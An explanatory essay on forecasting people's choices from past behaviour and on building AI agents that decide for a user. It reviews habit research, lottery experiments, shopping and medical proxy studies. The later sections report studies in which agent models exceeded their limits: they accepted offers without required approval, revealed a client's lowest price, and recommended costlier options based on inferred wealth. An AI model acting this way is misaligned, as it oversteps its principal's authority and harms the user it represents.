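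Some of the simulations still came close to the overall result. In an experiment on framing, which tests whether people choose differently when the same outcomes are presented as gains or as losses, the real effect was 0.76 standard deviations and the simulated effect was 0.94, but the correlation within groups was 0.003. In the experiment with the highest correlation, the simulated effect went in the wrong direction.

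This test may have been unusually hard because the released simulations used GPT-4.1-mini, a small and fairly old model, and because many of the experiments study biases that most people share, so a person's history may have little bearing on the result. Wang and colleagues therefore ran a second test, with six models, on how Democrats and Republicans feel about each other and how they think the other side feels about them. A person's party is directly relevant to these questions. The best model, GPT-5.4, had an average correlation of 0.222. The largest saving for any model was about 7%, even under favourable assumptions.

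Real answers did correct the models' average errors. With 500 of them, GPT-5.4's average distance from the real results fell from 26.5 points to 3.7. The differences between ratings were mostly between 24 and 38 points. But those answers came from the people the simulations were supposed to replace, so if the shelter is 100 supporters short, it would do better to keep telephoning than to simulate the rest.

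## Predicting people from their past choices

In the paid games, players' choices correlated 0.44 with their own choices two weeks later, and 0.11 with a model's predictions from a two-hour interview. A record of what someone did before is often the closest evidence a forecaster can get of what they will choose, and many organisations already keep such records. The shelter's accounts, for example, show who gave, how much and when.

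The first large test only partly supported the claim, taught early to psychology students, that past behaviour is the best predictor of future behaviour. Ouellette and Wood (1998), in *Habit and Intention in Everyday Life*, pooled 64 studies that had measured people's attitudes and past behaviour. On average, past behaviour correlated 0.39 with later behaviour, slightly better than attitudes (0.33) but clearly worse than intentions (0.54).

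### Habits and decisions

These averages mix two kinds of act. When people often repeat an act in the same setting, the setting begins to prompt it, as when a driver fastens her seat belt without deciding to. An act that comes up once or twice a year, or in changing circumstances, needs a fresh decision each time. Ouellette and Wood expected past behaviour to predict the first kind directly, and the second mainly through its influence on what people intend to do.

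The table shows what they found when they separated the studies. The standardised weights separate the contribution of past behaviour from that of intention.

| Kind of act | Examples | Correlation of past with later behaviour | Weight of past behaviour | Weight of intention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily or weekly, stable setting | Seat belts, exercise, going to church | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Once or twice a year, changing setting | Voting, giving blood, flu shots | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.62 |

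Signing up to give the shelter $20 a month looks much more like giving blood than like fastening a seat belt. On these figures, the shelter should give more weight to Dana's intentions than to her past donations when predicting whether she will sign up.

I'm not sure it should. Voting is also in the bottom row of the table, yet past turnout predicted voting better than people's own forecasts did in all three American elections that Rogers and Aida studied. They used official records, whereas the typical study in the 1998 review measured intentions, past behaviour and later behaviour with one question each. Self-reports like these tend to make intentions look more accurate than they are. The bottom row is also based on only a handful of studies, whose results differed a good deal. A shelter with accurate accounts has better data on past behaviour than most of those researchers had.

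Later reviews have generally found past behaviour to be a stronger predictor. *Laying the Foundation for Pregnancy Physical Activity Profiling* describes two of them. In one, by McEachan and colleagues, adding past behaviour to the theory of planned behaviour explained another 10.9% of the variance in health behaviours such as diet and safe sex. In the other, by Hagger and colleagues, past behaviour had a weight of 0.55 in predicting later behaviour. Among 3,559 people in *Does Intention Strength Moderate the Intention–Health Behavior Relationship for Covid-19 Protection Behaviors?*, later precautions against Covid-19 correlated 0.60 with past precautions and 0.45 with intentions. Most of these behaviours are things people do often, so the results fit the top row of the table and don't show how well past behaviour predicts rare acts.

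Even for frequent acts, habit doesn't always predict behavior better than intention does. *A Systematic Review Examining the Relationship Between Habit and Physical Activity Behavior* cites a pooled correlation of about 0.44 between habit and physical activity, close to the 0.41 that Yang and colleagues found for intentions to exercise. People who run every week probably still have to decide to go.

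According to Conner and Norman, a little experience with a behavior makes people's intentions better predictors of it, but a lot of experience makes them worse. For example, someone who has given blood twice knows what she is agreeing to when she plans to give again. But if she has taken the same bus every morning for ten years, she will probably take it tomorrow even if she decided last night not to.

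### When the setting changes

Neal, Wood and Quinn (2006) report in *Habits—A Repeat Performance* that about 45% of everyday behaviours recur in the same place almost every day. This makes much of life easy to predict as long as the place stays the same.

Wood, Tam and Guerrero Witt (2005), in *Changing circumstances disrupting habits*, followed 115 students who were transferring to Texas A&M University. About a month before their first semester there and again a month into it, the students reported how often they exercised, read a newspaper and watched television, and where and with whom they did so. Strong habits survived the move only when the circumstances stayed much the same.

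The researchers measured habits by multiplying a score for how often a student did something by a score for how constant the setting was. When they used frequency alone, the main result almost disappeared. It remained only for reading the newspaper, and only for one feature of the setting, whether other people were there. A forecaster whose log counts purchases but omits where and when they happened may therefore be unable to tell whether a habit will last when the setting changes.

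Verplanken and Wood (2006), in *Interventions to Break and Create Consumer Habits*, recommend trying to change people's habits when they are moving house or starting a new job, because the old cues are gone. That also makes data from before the change less reliable for predicting their choices.

Suppose Dana drops her change into an animal shelter's tin at the pet shop every Saturday when she buys dog food. If the shop closes, she may stop giving, even though she feels the same about the dogs. If she sets up a monthly payment instead, her bank repeats it, so to predict next month's $20 we only need to predict that she won't cancel. Her first decision to set up the payment is still hard to predict, because there is no past habit to predict it from.

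### Working out a preference from two choices

Ajzen complained in 1987 that past behaviour explains very little. Saying that someone is on time because she tends to be punctual only restates her behaviour. A forecaster can do without an explanation when someone faces the same choice again, but to predict a different choice, the forecaster has to find something in the old choices that carries over to the new one.

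Economists have a standard way of doing this for choices about risk. They assume that a person values an amount of money $x$ according to a formula such as

$$u(x)=\frac{x^{1-r}}{1-r}$$

and picks the option with the higher average value. The number $r$ expresses how cautious the person is. At $r=0$ only the average winnings matter, and a higher $r$ means that the person will give up more of those winnings for safety. (The example below needs $r$ to be less than 1.)

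Take someone who could have a 50% chance of $100, with nothing otherwise. She prefers a sure $40 to this gamble, although the gamble pays $50 on average. Then

$$40^{1-r}>0.5\times100^{1-r},\quad\text{so}\quad 0.4^{1-r}>0.5,\quad\text{which gives}\quad r>0.24$$

When she is offered a sure $30 instead, she takes the gamble. The same calculation with 30 in place of 40 gives $r<0.42$, so her two choices place her caution within a fairly narrow range.

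She should therefore also refuse a sure $25 in place of the same gamble, but this is a weak test, because anyone who turns down $30 and prefers more money to less will turn down $25. A better test uses a gamble she hasn't seen, such as a 25% chance of $100. This is worth $16 to her if $r$ is 0.24 and $9 if $r$ is 0.42. She should therefore refuse a sure $5 and accept a sure $20, although someone who cared only about the average payoff would hold out for $25. Her two earlier choices don't determine whether she would accept $12, so the forecaster would need to see a third choice.

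Real people break the formula in systematic ways. Under the formula, someone who takes a sure $30 over an 80% chance of $40 should also prefer a 25% chance of $30 to a 20% chance of $40, because both chances have been cut to a quarter. Many people switch to the $40, so a forecaster who used the formula and knew only their first choice would get the second one wrong. The French economist Maurice Allais drew attention to reversals of this kind in 1953.

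### Choices against written instructions

Two choices reveal a lot about a person's attitude to risk, but the person could perhaps describe it instead. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compared the two methods directly, using AI agents that made choices for real people.

American adults first chose between two lotteries in each of 13 pairs. Two pairs were easy because one lottery was plainly better or paid much more on average. Five were hard, with similar average payouts and no obvious shortcut, and six tested for reversals like the one Allais described. Participants then wrote instructions telling an AI agent how to choose lotteries for them. They could look back at their choices while writing and had to spend at least a minute on the instructions. Finally, they chose for themselves in 13 new pairs that resembled the old ones.

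Participants earned $5 plus the outcome of one lottery. The lottery might come from their own later choices or from an agent's choices on their behalf, so vague instructions could cost them money. Ellis and Huang didn't say that they would grade the agents against the later choices, since participants might then have tried to match their instructions. They excluded 6 people whose instructions were useless and 23 who had pasted text into them, which left 267 participants.

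The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The table shows how often each source of predictions matched a participant's later choices. A coin toss would match them 50% of the time.

| Source of the prediction | Match with later choices |
|---|---|
| Claude, told nothing about the person | 65% |
| Claude, given two easy choices | 68% |
| Claude, given the person's instructions | 71% |
| Claude, given instructions that Claude wrote from the 13 choices | 73% |
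| Claude, given all 13 choices | 74% |
| Economic formula fitted to the 13 choices | 75% |

The 3-point difference between choices and instructions is statistically solid, but for ten people with 13 lotteries each, it means about four more correct predictions out of 130. The first row is a better baseline than a coin toss, because Claude was already right 65% of the time when it knew nothing about the person. Instructions added 6 points to that, and choices added 9.

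Two choices from the hard pairs or the Allais pairs predicted as well as the instructions did, but two from the easy pairs did not, presumably because nearly everyone answers those alike. Adding more choices helped, but by less each time. The last row uses the utility formula from the example above, with an allowance for random slips, and its result is not statistically different from Claude's 74%. For this sort of problem, a language model has no clear advantage over a method that economists could have run decades ago.

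### Why the instructions fell short

Ellis and Huang attribute the problem to how people write. Claude, shown the same choices and task as a participant, wrote instructions that worked about as well as the choices themselves, so the relevant information can be put into words. People's instructions averaged 239 characters and Claude's 1,546. People used "highest" and "chance" much more often than Claude, which used "expected" and "value" more.

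This is good evidence that the participants' instructions lacked something, but weaker evidence about what people are capable of. Claude's text was a summary of 13 choices, so it was almost certain to reflect them, and a person paid a few dollars may not have wanted to write six times as much. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 also had difficulty writing instructions. When it followed its own, it matched only 71% of choices, no better than when it followed the participants'. With Claude's instructions, it matched 74%.

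Ellis and Huang also found that the two agents' accuracy differed less for people whose instructions resembled Claude's. The relationship is weak, since similarity accounted for only about 1% of the variation in that difference.

The results varied widely between people. Predictions from past choices were more accurate for 46% of participants and predictions from the instructions for 28%, with the rest tied. The two methods did about equally well for people whose first 13 choices contained no Allais-type reversals. Each reversal was associated with a drop in accuracy of 4.1 points for the instructions and 2.6 points for the choices. Ellis and Huang suggest that people with more reversals have more complicated preferences, which they can act on but can't explain. Some of them may also have been choosing carelessly, which would make them hard to predict by any method.

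People were poor judges of which method suited them. Participants had to pick one of the two agents to act for them, and 82% picked the one they expected to do at least as well as the other. Excluding ties, however, only 56% picked the one that did better, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance.

An agent given both kinds of information won't necessarily use the better one. When the choices and the instructions pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 49% of the time.

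The main reason for caution is that the test closely resembled the training material. The later lotteries were slight variations on the earlier ones, two repeated earlier problems with prizes ten times as large, and the whole session took about half an hour. These are the most favourable conditions for predicting from past choices. Instructions might do better for a new kind of decision, where there are no past choices to use. For example, "Never give money to anyone who phones during dinner" would cover charities that Dana hasn't heard of yet.

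### Shoppers, one click at a time

Predicting what a particular shopper does next is harder than predicting a choice between lotteries. A lottery has a few prizes and probabilities, while a shop may have millions of products, and a shopper can search, compare, read reviews or give up.

The best public data for this come from OPeRA, a collection of real Amazon shopping sessions whose participants also explained some of their actions and answered questions about themselves. *Customer-R1* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) used 527 of these sessions, from 49 people. At each step, a language model received the shopper's actions so far in the session, the current page, and a "persona" describing the shopper's background, personality and shopping preferences. It then had to predict the exact next action, including which button or link the shopper clicked or, if they typed a search, the words they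 used.

The model was Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The researchers tested it before any training of their own, after training it to imitate shoppers' recorded actions, and after further training that rewarded correct predictions. The top row of the table, which is not from the paper, shows the result of always predicting the most common answer, calculated from the counts for the whole dataset.

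| Method | Exact next action | Type of action | How the session ends (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonest-answer guess | not known | 18% | 0.46 |
| Untrained model | 7.3% | 25.7% | 0.41 |
| Trained to imitate | 35.1% | 56.4% | 0.66 |
| Trained to imitate, then rewarded | 39.6% | 61.2% | 0.79 |

The type of action is a category such as reading reviews or choosing a size. A session ends when the shopper either clicks a purchase button, as happened in about 60% of sessions, or leaves. The untrained model did worse at predicting this outcome than the rule "everybody buys". Training on real behaviour improved its predictions substantially. Earlier work by Lu and colleagues on a private set of shopping logs also found that prompting alone failed to reproduce how real customers behave.

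It's less clear how much the trained model learned about individuals. Removing the persona lowered its accuracy on the exact next action by only 1.8 points. Most of the information was evidently in the session itself, and someone with a full basket on a checkout page is likely to buy, whoever they are. The persona mattered far more for predicting how the session ended, where the score fell from 0.79 to 0.60 without it. That could mean that knowing someone's attitude to spending helps predict whether they will buy. But with only 49 shoppers, a persona can also identify the shopper. If the same people's other sessions were in the training data, the model may have learned that a particular person usually buys.

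Newer and larger models might need less training, but I know of no good test of this on actions. In *Architecture-Sensitive Supervised Fine-Tuning for Screen-Conditioned Action Prediction*, Bissa, Vyas and Jain (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 screens from OPeRA and from phone apps, and compared the models' explanations of what the user was thinking with real ones. The two models scored 0.46 and 0.48 out of 1 for similarity, and a small model trained on such explanations scored 0.78. A trained model has an advantage because it has learned how these explanations are usually phrased, and a model that imitates a shopper's reasons well may still predict the wrong click.

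Longer histories help with the simpler question of what a person likes. In *AlignUSER*, Bougie, Marconi and colleagues (2026) gave each of 1,000 simulated users a real person's viewing and rating history, followed by 20 items, half of which the person had picked. The simulations correctly classified 82% of films, 84% of books and 81% of video games.

Guessing would get 50%, but people mostly pick popular things, so answering yes to anything famous would probably also beat 50%, without using the person's history. The task is more realistic, and harder, when the person passed over most of the items. With 2 picked films out of 20, the simulations found fewer than half of the real picks. The reported accuracy for that version was 71%, below the 90% that anyone could get by always answering no. But the other scores in the same table imply an accuracy above 90%, so I wouldn't put much weight on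 the 71%.

### Choices in the laboratory

In 2025, Binz and colleagues published Centaur, a model that predicts people's choices in psychology experiments. They trained Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, on text versions of 160 experiments, including gambling, memory and learning tasks, in which some 60,000 people had made more than 10 million choices. In nearly every experiment, Centaur predicted the choices of new participants better than the specialised models that psychologists had built for that task.

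As with the shoppers, the improvement came from training on behaviour rather than from clever prompting. Bissa and colleagues also cite later work by Binz's group, in which training a language model to be a helpful assistant made its answers match the spread of human answers less closely. This may be part of the reason the shopping model did so badly before it was trained on behaviour, since it had learned to help shoppers rather than to act like them.

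A model can predict new participants' choices well by guessing the most common choice for everyone. Centaur's input includes each participant's earlier choices in the same task, so it can do better, but a high average score isn't enough to tell how much better. Namazova and colleagues made the related argument in 2025 that success across whole tasks doesn't establish that Centaur can stand in for an individual participant.

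Predicting more rounds of the same task can't show whether people choose similarly in other situations. Someone who gambles cautiously with slot machines on a screen may or may not be cautious with a mortgage.

### Prices, shelves and bus passes

A purchase reflects both what a person wants and what was on offer. Suppose Dana buys the shop's own dog food for $30 every month, while a better-known brand costs $45. Her purchases show that the brand isn't worth an extra $15 to her. If the brand drops to $35, the shop can't predict from those purchases whether she will switch, however many months they cover. A single month in which she bought the brand for $8 more than the shop's own food would be more informative than years of identical receipts. It would show that the most she would pay extra for the brand is between $8 and $15, much as the two lottery choices placed a value on the gamble. The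 shop could then predict that she will switch when the difference is only $5.

If a shop stocks only one brand of dog food, a customer's purchases there don't show whether she prefers it to other brands. A model trained on those purchases would still predict perfectly which brand she buys, but it might fail once a competing shop opened nearby and sold other brands.

Access can change behaviour quickly. Wood and colleagues describe a study by Bamberg, Ajzen and Schmidt in which students received a prepaid bus pass. The students changed their habits of taking or not taking the bus, and their attitudes to it became more favourable. A forecaster who had a year of their earlier travel records, or who had carefully measured their attitudes to buses before they received the pass, would have confidently made the wrong prediction.

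One remedy is to record the circumstances along with the choice. *Large Behavior Model* (2026) describes a language model that predicts retail purchases from written summaries of customers' transaction histories. The paper reports that what the model learned carried over to other retailers, markets and kinds of decision when the summaries explicitly described the customer's situation and surroundings. The summaries omit much of the transaction data, as the paper acknowledges, and they cannot include prices the customer has never faced.

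### Six years ahead

Most of the forecasts so far looked ahead by minutes, weeks or a few months. The Fragile Families Challenge, described in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik et al., 2020), looked ahead six years. Researchers had followed several thousand American families since the birth of a child, and 160 teams competed to predict how 4,242 of these families were doing when the child was 15. The teams had nearly 13,000 pieces of information from the child's first nine years and could use any method. The six outcomes included the child's school grades, whether the family had been evicted and whether the main carer had lost a job.

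The best entries explained about a fifth of the variation in grades and in material hardship, and around 5% in the other outcomes. They were barely better than a simple model that used four facts. Three were about the mother when the child was born, and the fourth was the same outcome, or something close to it, measured at age 9.

Unlike buying dog food, these outcomes depend partly on other people. An eviction is partly the landlord's decision and a layoff is the employer's, so no record of a family's own behaviour could have fully predicted them. But events like these also upset forecasts about choices. If Dana has given the shelter $20 every December for three years, it can reasonably expect another $20 this December. If her rent goes up in the spring, she may give less, but the shelter's accounts won't show that until December.

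## Training an agent to decide for someone

Suppose Dana lets a personal agent manage her spending. Most months she moves $20 for a dog shelter into an account labelled "dogs", but she usually spends it on takeaways before donating any of it. From her bank records, the agent can predict quite confidently that she will do the same next month. The agent still has to decide what to do with the $20, and the prediction doesn't settle whether it should order the takeaway for her.

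The agent could do what Dana would have done, or what she would endorse if she thought it over. For most decisions, such as which dog food to reorder, these are the same. Doctors and families face a similar problem when a patient can no longer decide. The usual standard is substituted judgement, which *Paediatric Preference Prediction* (2026) splits into a question about what the patient would have decided and a moral claim that others ought to act on the answer. Records of past choices can help answer the question but can't establish the moral claim.

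### The case for what Dana would endorse

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) argue in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* that behaviour can be a poor guide to what people want. In their example, a party guest who empties a bowl of crisps may be hoping that the host will move it out of reach. A well-meaning host who judges only by what people eat will bring more crisps.

They turn the idea into a model of someone using an online platform. An impulsive part of the user reacts to each item first, and if the item appeals to it, the user moves straight to the next one. A more thoughtful part decides whether to leave only when an item doesn't appeal to the impulsive part. Suppose a viewer wants five videos on average, each of these is worth 3 points to her, and every video takes up time that would be worth 1 point to her if she spent it on something else. If each video has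 a probability $p$ of triggering the next one automatically, she will watch another $p/(1-p)$ videos on average after she has had enough, and lose a point on each.

| Chance that a video triggers the next | Average number watched | Net value to the viewer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 | 10 |
| 50% | 6 | 9 |
| 90% | 14 | 1 |
| 95% | 24 | −9 |

A platform that measures only viewing would count the third row as a great improvement on the first. In the last row, a viewer who foresees the outcome won't open the app. Kleinberg and colleagues use this to explain why heavy users sometimes quit abruptly. Yet a viewer who really wanted 14 videos would end up 28 points better off, and her viewing log could be identical.

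The model depends on the assumption that the thoughtful part of someone is the real person. Some people are too strict with themselves when they reflect, and an agent that always followed the thoughtful part would, for example, never let them order a takeaway meal.

There is some evidence of the same conflict on Twitter. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested whether people wanted the tweets that the site's algorithm chose by predicting what they would reply to, share or linger over. In February 2023 they collected the algorithm's first ten tweets for each of 806 users, along with the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. Users then said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one. Overall, they rated the algorithm's choices 0.06 standard deviations higher than the latest tweets,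 but they rated its political choices 0.18 standard deviations lower than the political tweets among the latest ones. Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm kept people on the site for longer.

Both differences are small, so they don't justify distrusting behaviour in general. The conflict appeared in political tweets, where the algorithm picked much angrier ones. Relying on what people say also has drawbacks. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked the tweets by users' answers, the selection became less angry and less partisan, but the drop in partisanship was mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards the user's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. A user's quick yes or no to a tweet may also differ from what they would say after thinking about it.

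Some kinds of behaviour seem to match people's values better than others. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared the values that 715 American users of X said they held with the values expressed in posts. Posts from accounts people followed tended to match their values, with an average correlation of 0.30, while posts the algorithm promoted tended to go against them (−0.15). The posts people liked or reposted matched their values fairly well, but the posts they replied to hardly did. For Democrats, the correlation for replies was slightly negative, perhaps because people often reply to argue. The study recorded fewer than 1,000 likes, reposts and replies, and only 6.8% of them were replies, so the result for replies is uncertain, though plausible. An agent that treated every reaction as a sign of approval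 might conclude that someone likes the people they argue with.

### The case for what Dana would do

The agent has to find out what Dana would endorse, and the obvious source is what she says about herself, though such descriptions can easily be too flattering. In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, Fell (2026) helped 12 people in the UK build agents to represent them in household energy decisions. A model first wrote a description of each person from their survey answers, and participants often toned it down. One participant, described as environmentally responsible, said "whether I really am is another matter".

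Others moved towards a more flattering picture of themselves. One participant thought that cheap energy for poorer households should cost more at busy times, partly to discourage people from watching TV all day. The agent stressed how hard it can be for these households to change when they use power, and the participant decided that this captured everything they wanted. The agent may have changed the participant's mind for good reasons, but it may also have described someone more sympathetic than the person making the choice.

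An agent that took Dana's posts as a guide to her considered values might give $20 to every animal charity that wrote to her, and she might not find out until her rent payment failed.

Another advantage of imitation is that someone can test it by hiding some of Dana's real choices from the agent and seeing whether it predicts them. There is no comparable record of what she would endorse. Asking her afterwards whether she approves isn't a reliable test, because seeing the agent's answer may change her preference. Several of Fell's participants preferred the agent's answer to their own once they had seen it.

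Imitating Dana's usual behaviour is therefore the better default, and she can ask for something else when she wants it. If she writes "Send the shelter $20 on payday, before I can spend it", she is telling the agent to override her usual behaviour, and she has specified the amount and the time. She doesn't give the agent that authority by writing "I ought to give more".

### How well relatives predict

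Relatives are often wrong about what treatment a patient would choose, even though a husband or daughter knows far more about the patient than an agent could learn from posts. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) describes a 2006 review of 16 studies. Patients said which treatments they would want in imagined situations, such as whether doctors should restart their heart if it stopped during a long coma, and their relatives or other proxies predicted the answers. The predictions were right about 68% of the time across 2,595 pairs of patients and proxies.

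Proxies the patient had chosen did no better than the next of kin the law would appoint. Discussing treatment beforehand didn't help either. According to *I Wish I Knew* (2025), these discussions seem only to make proxies less likely to say they don't know.

Shalowitz and colleagues then tested a rule based on what most Americans want, applied the same way to every patient. It predicted that patients would want life-saving treatment if it gave them at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate, and would otherwise refuse it. In the scenarios that allowed a comparison, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and the proxies, who knew the patients, were right 78.4% of the time. Both figures are higher than 68%, probably because these scenarios were easier. The rule and the proxies may have been right about different patients, in which case combining them could be more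 accurate than using either alone.

In a real hospital, some proxies may give more weight to the patient's well-being than to the patient's preferences. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* (2019) mentions a study in which 78% of proxies did this. A proxy may also accurately remember a view that the patient no longer holds. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their preferences unpredictably.

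Researchers have begun to test whether machines can do better. In *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), Starke and colleagues used survey data from 1,811 Swiss participants to train three models. The first used demographics, the second used information that health records are likely to contain, and the third added more about the person's own preferences. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) reports that accuracy reached 70.6% at best. That is close to the 68% for relatives, but the people and the questions were different. It is also hard to judge how well the models predict individual preferences without knowing how accurate it would be to guess the most common answer for everyone.

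Earp and colleagues propose a more personal predictor, a language model fine-tuned on the patient's own emails, posts and other records, but they have not yet completed and tested a detailed prototype. In *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, Marchegiani (2026) objects that such a model would fail whatever the records contain. If the patient once wrote about life support, the family should read the original words, with the date and any sign that the patient was joking, because fine-tuning would strip away that context. If the patient never wrote anything relevant, the model would write what people in general tend to say, but in the patient's style. Marchegiani would instead use AI to search the records and show the family the original statements.

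This objection is strong when the model mainly learns to sound like someone, but weaker when it learns from a record of their choices, because many small clues can add up to a good prediction. Dana also has an advantage over these patients because her agent can ask her.

### Building the agent and testing it

Training should start with the decision the agent will make. If it will answer charity requests, the most useful data are the earlier requests Dana received, with the amounts, the dates and her responses. The requests she ignored matter as much as the ones she accepted. Her bank statement lists only the gifts, so an agent trained on it alone might predict that she always says yes. If the record is too short, the agent can offer her a few small choices with real money. Ellis and Huang's agents learned as much from just two well-chosen lottery pairs as from the participants' own short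 instructions.

The agent's builders should then hold back some of Dana's real choices for testing. The most recent ones are best, because the agent will have to predict later choices from earlier ones. They should also be choices Dana made before seeing any suggestion from the agent. Otherwise, the test may partly measure how persuasive the agent is.

Suppose two agents are tested on 15 charity requests held back from training, 12 of which Dana refused. One agent refuses everything and is right 80% of the time. The other correctly predicts two of her three gifts but also pays two charities that she turned down, so it makes three mistakes and scores 80% as well. Which agent is better depends on which mistakes are worse for Dana. She can make up for a missed gift next week, but she may find it awkward to ask a charity for her money back. With only 15 choices, a single lucky guess raises the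 score by almost 7 percentage points, so these scores are weak evidence of how well either agent predicts her choices.

Dana's posts can help decide what to ask her and when. They show that she cares about dogs, that her car has broken down and perhaps that she has moved house. They are much less useful for predicting trade-offs, such as how much of the repair money she would give to the shelter, because people seldom post about what they gave up. The builders can run the test with and without the posts, and leave the posts out if they don't improve the predictions.

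When the agent does use a post, Marchegiani's method is worth borrowing. The agent could ask Dana, "On 3 March you wrote that your car repair cost $900. Do you still want to give $20 this month?" She can then see the evidence and correct it, which she couldn't do if the agent relied on a hidden summary describing her as generous but short of money.

### When to ask

Suppose that the agent matches Dana's choices 74% of the time, as Claude did with past choices in Ellis and Huang's experiment. If each mistake costs her $20, acting without asking costs an average of 0.26 × $20, or $5.20. If being interrupted costs her only $1 in time and irritation, the agent should ask. In general, with a match rate of $p$, a loss of $L$ per mistake and a cost of $c$ per question, it should ask whenever

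$$(1-p)\,L>c,\quad\text{which means}\quad p<1-\frac{c}{L}$$

Here the threshold is 1 − 1/20, so the agent should keep asking until its match rate passes 95%. The threshold rises with the cost of a mistake, from 50% when a mistake costs $2 to 99.8% when it costs $500.

An average match rate can be misleading because some choices are much easier to predict than others. The 74% in Ellis and Huang's experiment combined 99% on the two easy lottery pairs with about 70% on the other eleven. If each mistake cost $20 and each question to the person cost $1, an agent that chose without asking would lose an average of 20 cents on an easy pair and about $6 on a harder one. Over all 13 pairs, never asking would cost about $67, always asking would cost $13, and asking only about the eleven harder pairs would cost $11.40.

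To do this, the agent needs a reliable estimate of its confidence in each prediction, and that takes a lot of data. Even an agent that never made a mistake would need to make 59 predictions before anyone could be 95% confident that it was right at least 95% of the time. If Dana gets one charity request a month, that would take almost five years. A new agent should therefore ask about nearly everything that matters.

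The formula leaves out another benefit of asking. The agent will carry out Dana's answer, so each answer adds a real choice to the record rather than a hypothetical one. But each question probably becomes more of a burden as the number of questions rises. Someone who gets 20 a day may start approving them without reading them.

Dana can reduce the number by setting limits. If the agent is selling her bicycle, for example, she might let it accept $150 or more on its own, tell it to ask her about offers between $120 and $150, and forbid it to accept less than $120. Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, tested 17 freely downloadable models with limits like these in simulated negotiations. The models breached at least one duty to the person they represented in 48% of the agreements they reached. Some accepted offers without the required approval, and some told the other side the lowest price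 they could take. A simple program that otherwise negotiated well lost its entire gain when Liu added one sentence revealing its limit. However, the simulated opponents were built to exploit such slips more aggressively than today's AI negotiators usually do.

Most of these models ran with their reasoning turned off, so the best current models may do better. Still, Dana can't assume an agent will respect a limit just because she set one. Liu tried remedies on only one model, and neither prompting nor a safeguard written in code helped much.

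In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 American adults and found that many liked the idea of an agent that does the work but leaves the final decision to them. Respondents were more willing to delegate travel and communication than health or professional matters. These are also stated preferences, since the questions were about imagined agents. People who say they want to approve everything may tire of it once they use a real agent.

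### Can people tell whether an agent suits them?

If Dana decides when her agent is good enough to act alone, the evidence so far suggests that she will often judge it badly. In Ellis and Huang's experiment, participants chose the better of two agents about as often as they would have by chance. Those who picked the agent that followed their written instructions thought it was more accurate than the other, but on average it was less accurate. Those who picked the agent that used their past choices were right that it was better but greatly overestimated the difference.

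Helping to build an agent may increase people's confidence in it more than it improves the agent's accuracy. At the end of Fell's study, 10 of the 12 participants strongly agreed that their agent represented their preferences well. When people and agents then answered the same new questions separately, some agents agreed with their owners almost completely and others hardly at all. The agents never gave a neutral answer, though people sometimes did. One question was about slowing electric car charging when little renewable power was available. Every agent that took the opposite side from its owner was in favour, while their owners worried about needing the car in a hurry.

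Participants had good reasons to be impressed, because they had seen the agent's answers improve as they corrected its description during the interview. Each participant also saw only one agent, so nobody could notice how similar the agents' answers were. Agents did best on questions where most people agreed, but guessing the most common answer also works well on those questions. Fell compares the participants' reaction to the way people find a vague horoscope surprisingly personal. The study had 12 participants and an unfamiliar subject, so it can't show how common such overtrust is. Some of the mismatches may also come from people changing their own answers.

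A poor agent may also go unnoticed because its owner never sees what a better one would have achieved. Liu cites a trial at Anthropic in which AI agents traded on behalf of employees. Model quality affected the prices, but the employees didn't notice the difference.

Written instructions create a similar problem. According to Ellis and Huang, Imas and colleagues found in 2025 that people differ a great deal in how well they can state their preferences to an agent, and that these differences carry over into their economic results. A traveller who asks only for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington may get a very long layover and a non-refundable ticket. In Ellis and Huang's own data, the advantage of using past choices was smaller among people who were patient and comfortable with AI, possibly because they wrote better instructions or were more willing to make the effort. Learning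 from choices may therefore be most useful for people who find it hard to explain what they want.

Before Dana lets the agent act alone, it should show her how well it predicted the choices its builders held back from training, the score it would have gotten by always saying no, and a list of its mistakes. A well-written description of herself is more likely to charm her into trusting the agent than a list of mistakes is.

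### When an agent guesses what its user can afford

An agent that understands Dana's circumstances can also use them against her. In *Et Tu, Brute?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models identical requests from 32 invented users, half rich and half in financial trouble. In most tests, the models could look up the user's profile or read their emails before recommending flights, health insurance or graduate programmes. Eight of the 13 systematically recommended more expensive options to the rich users. Claude Opus 4.8 recommended flights that cost an average of $198 more to rich users, and insurance that cost an average of $284 a month more.

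Recommending more expensive flights to richer users can be reasonable if the agent is designed to imitate them, since richer people often do buy more expensive tickets. It is much harder to defend when the user has asked for the cheapest flight. Even then, Gemini 2.5 Flash's recommendations averaged $336 for rich users and $128 for poor ones, although both groups had the same flights to choose from, starting at $91. For GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8, the gap was about $20.

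The models' recommendations varied with the user's wealth even without a profile that stated it. When Gemini 2.5 Flash could open only two emails, it almost always opened the two about money, and its flight recommendations then differed by $175. Hiding financial information removed most of the gap, but hiding the user's employment increased GPT-5.5's insurance gap by 40%, perhaps because the model relied more on the remaining financial clues.

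A maximum price in dollars worked much better than the word "cheapest" and nearly closed the gap for most of the capable models. Gemini 2.5 Flash was again an exception. The users were invented and either clearly rich or clearly poor, so the effect may be smaller with real inboxes, where signs of wealth are more mixed.

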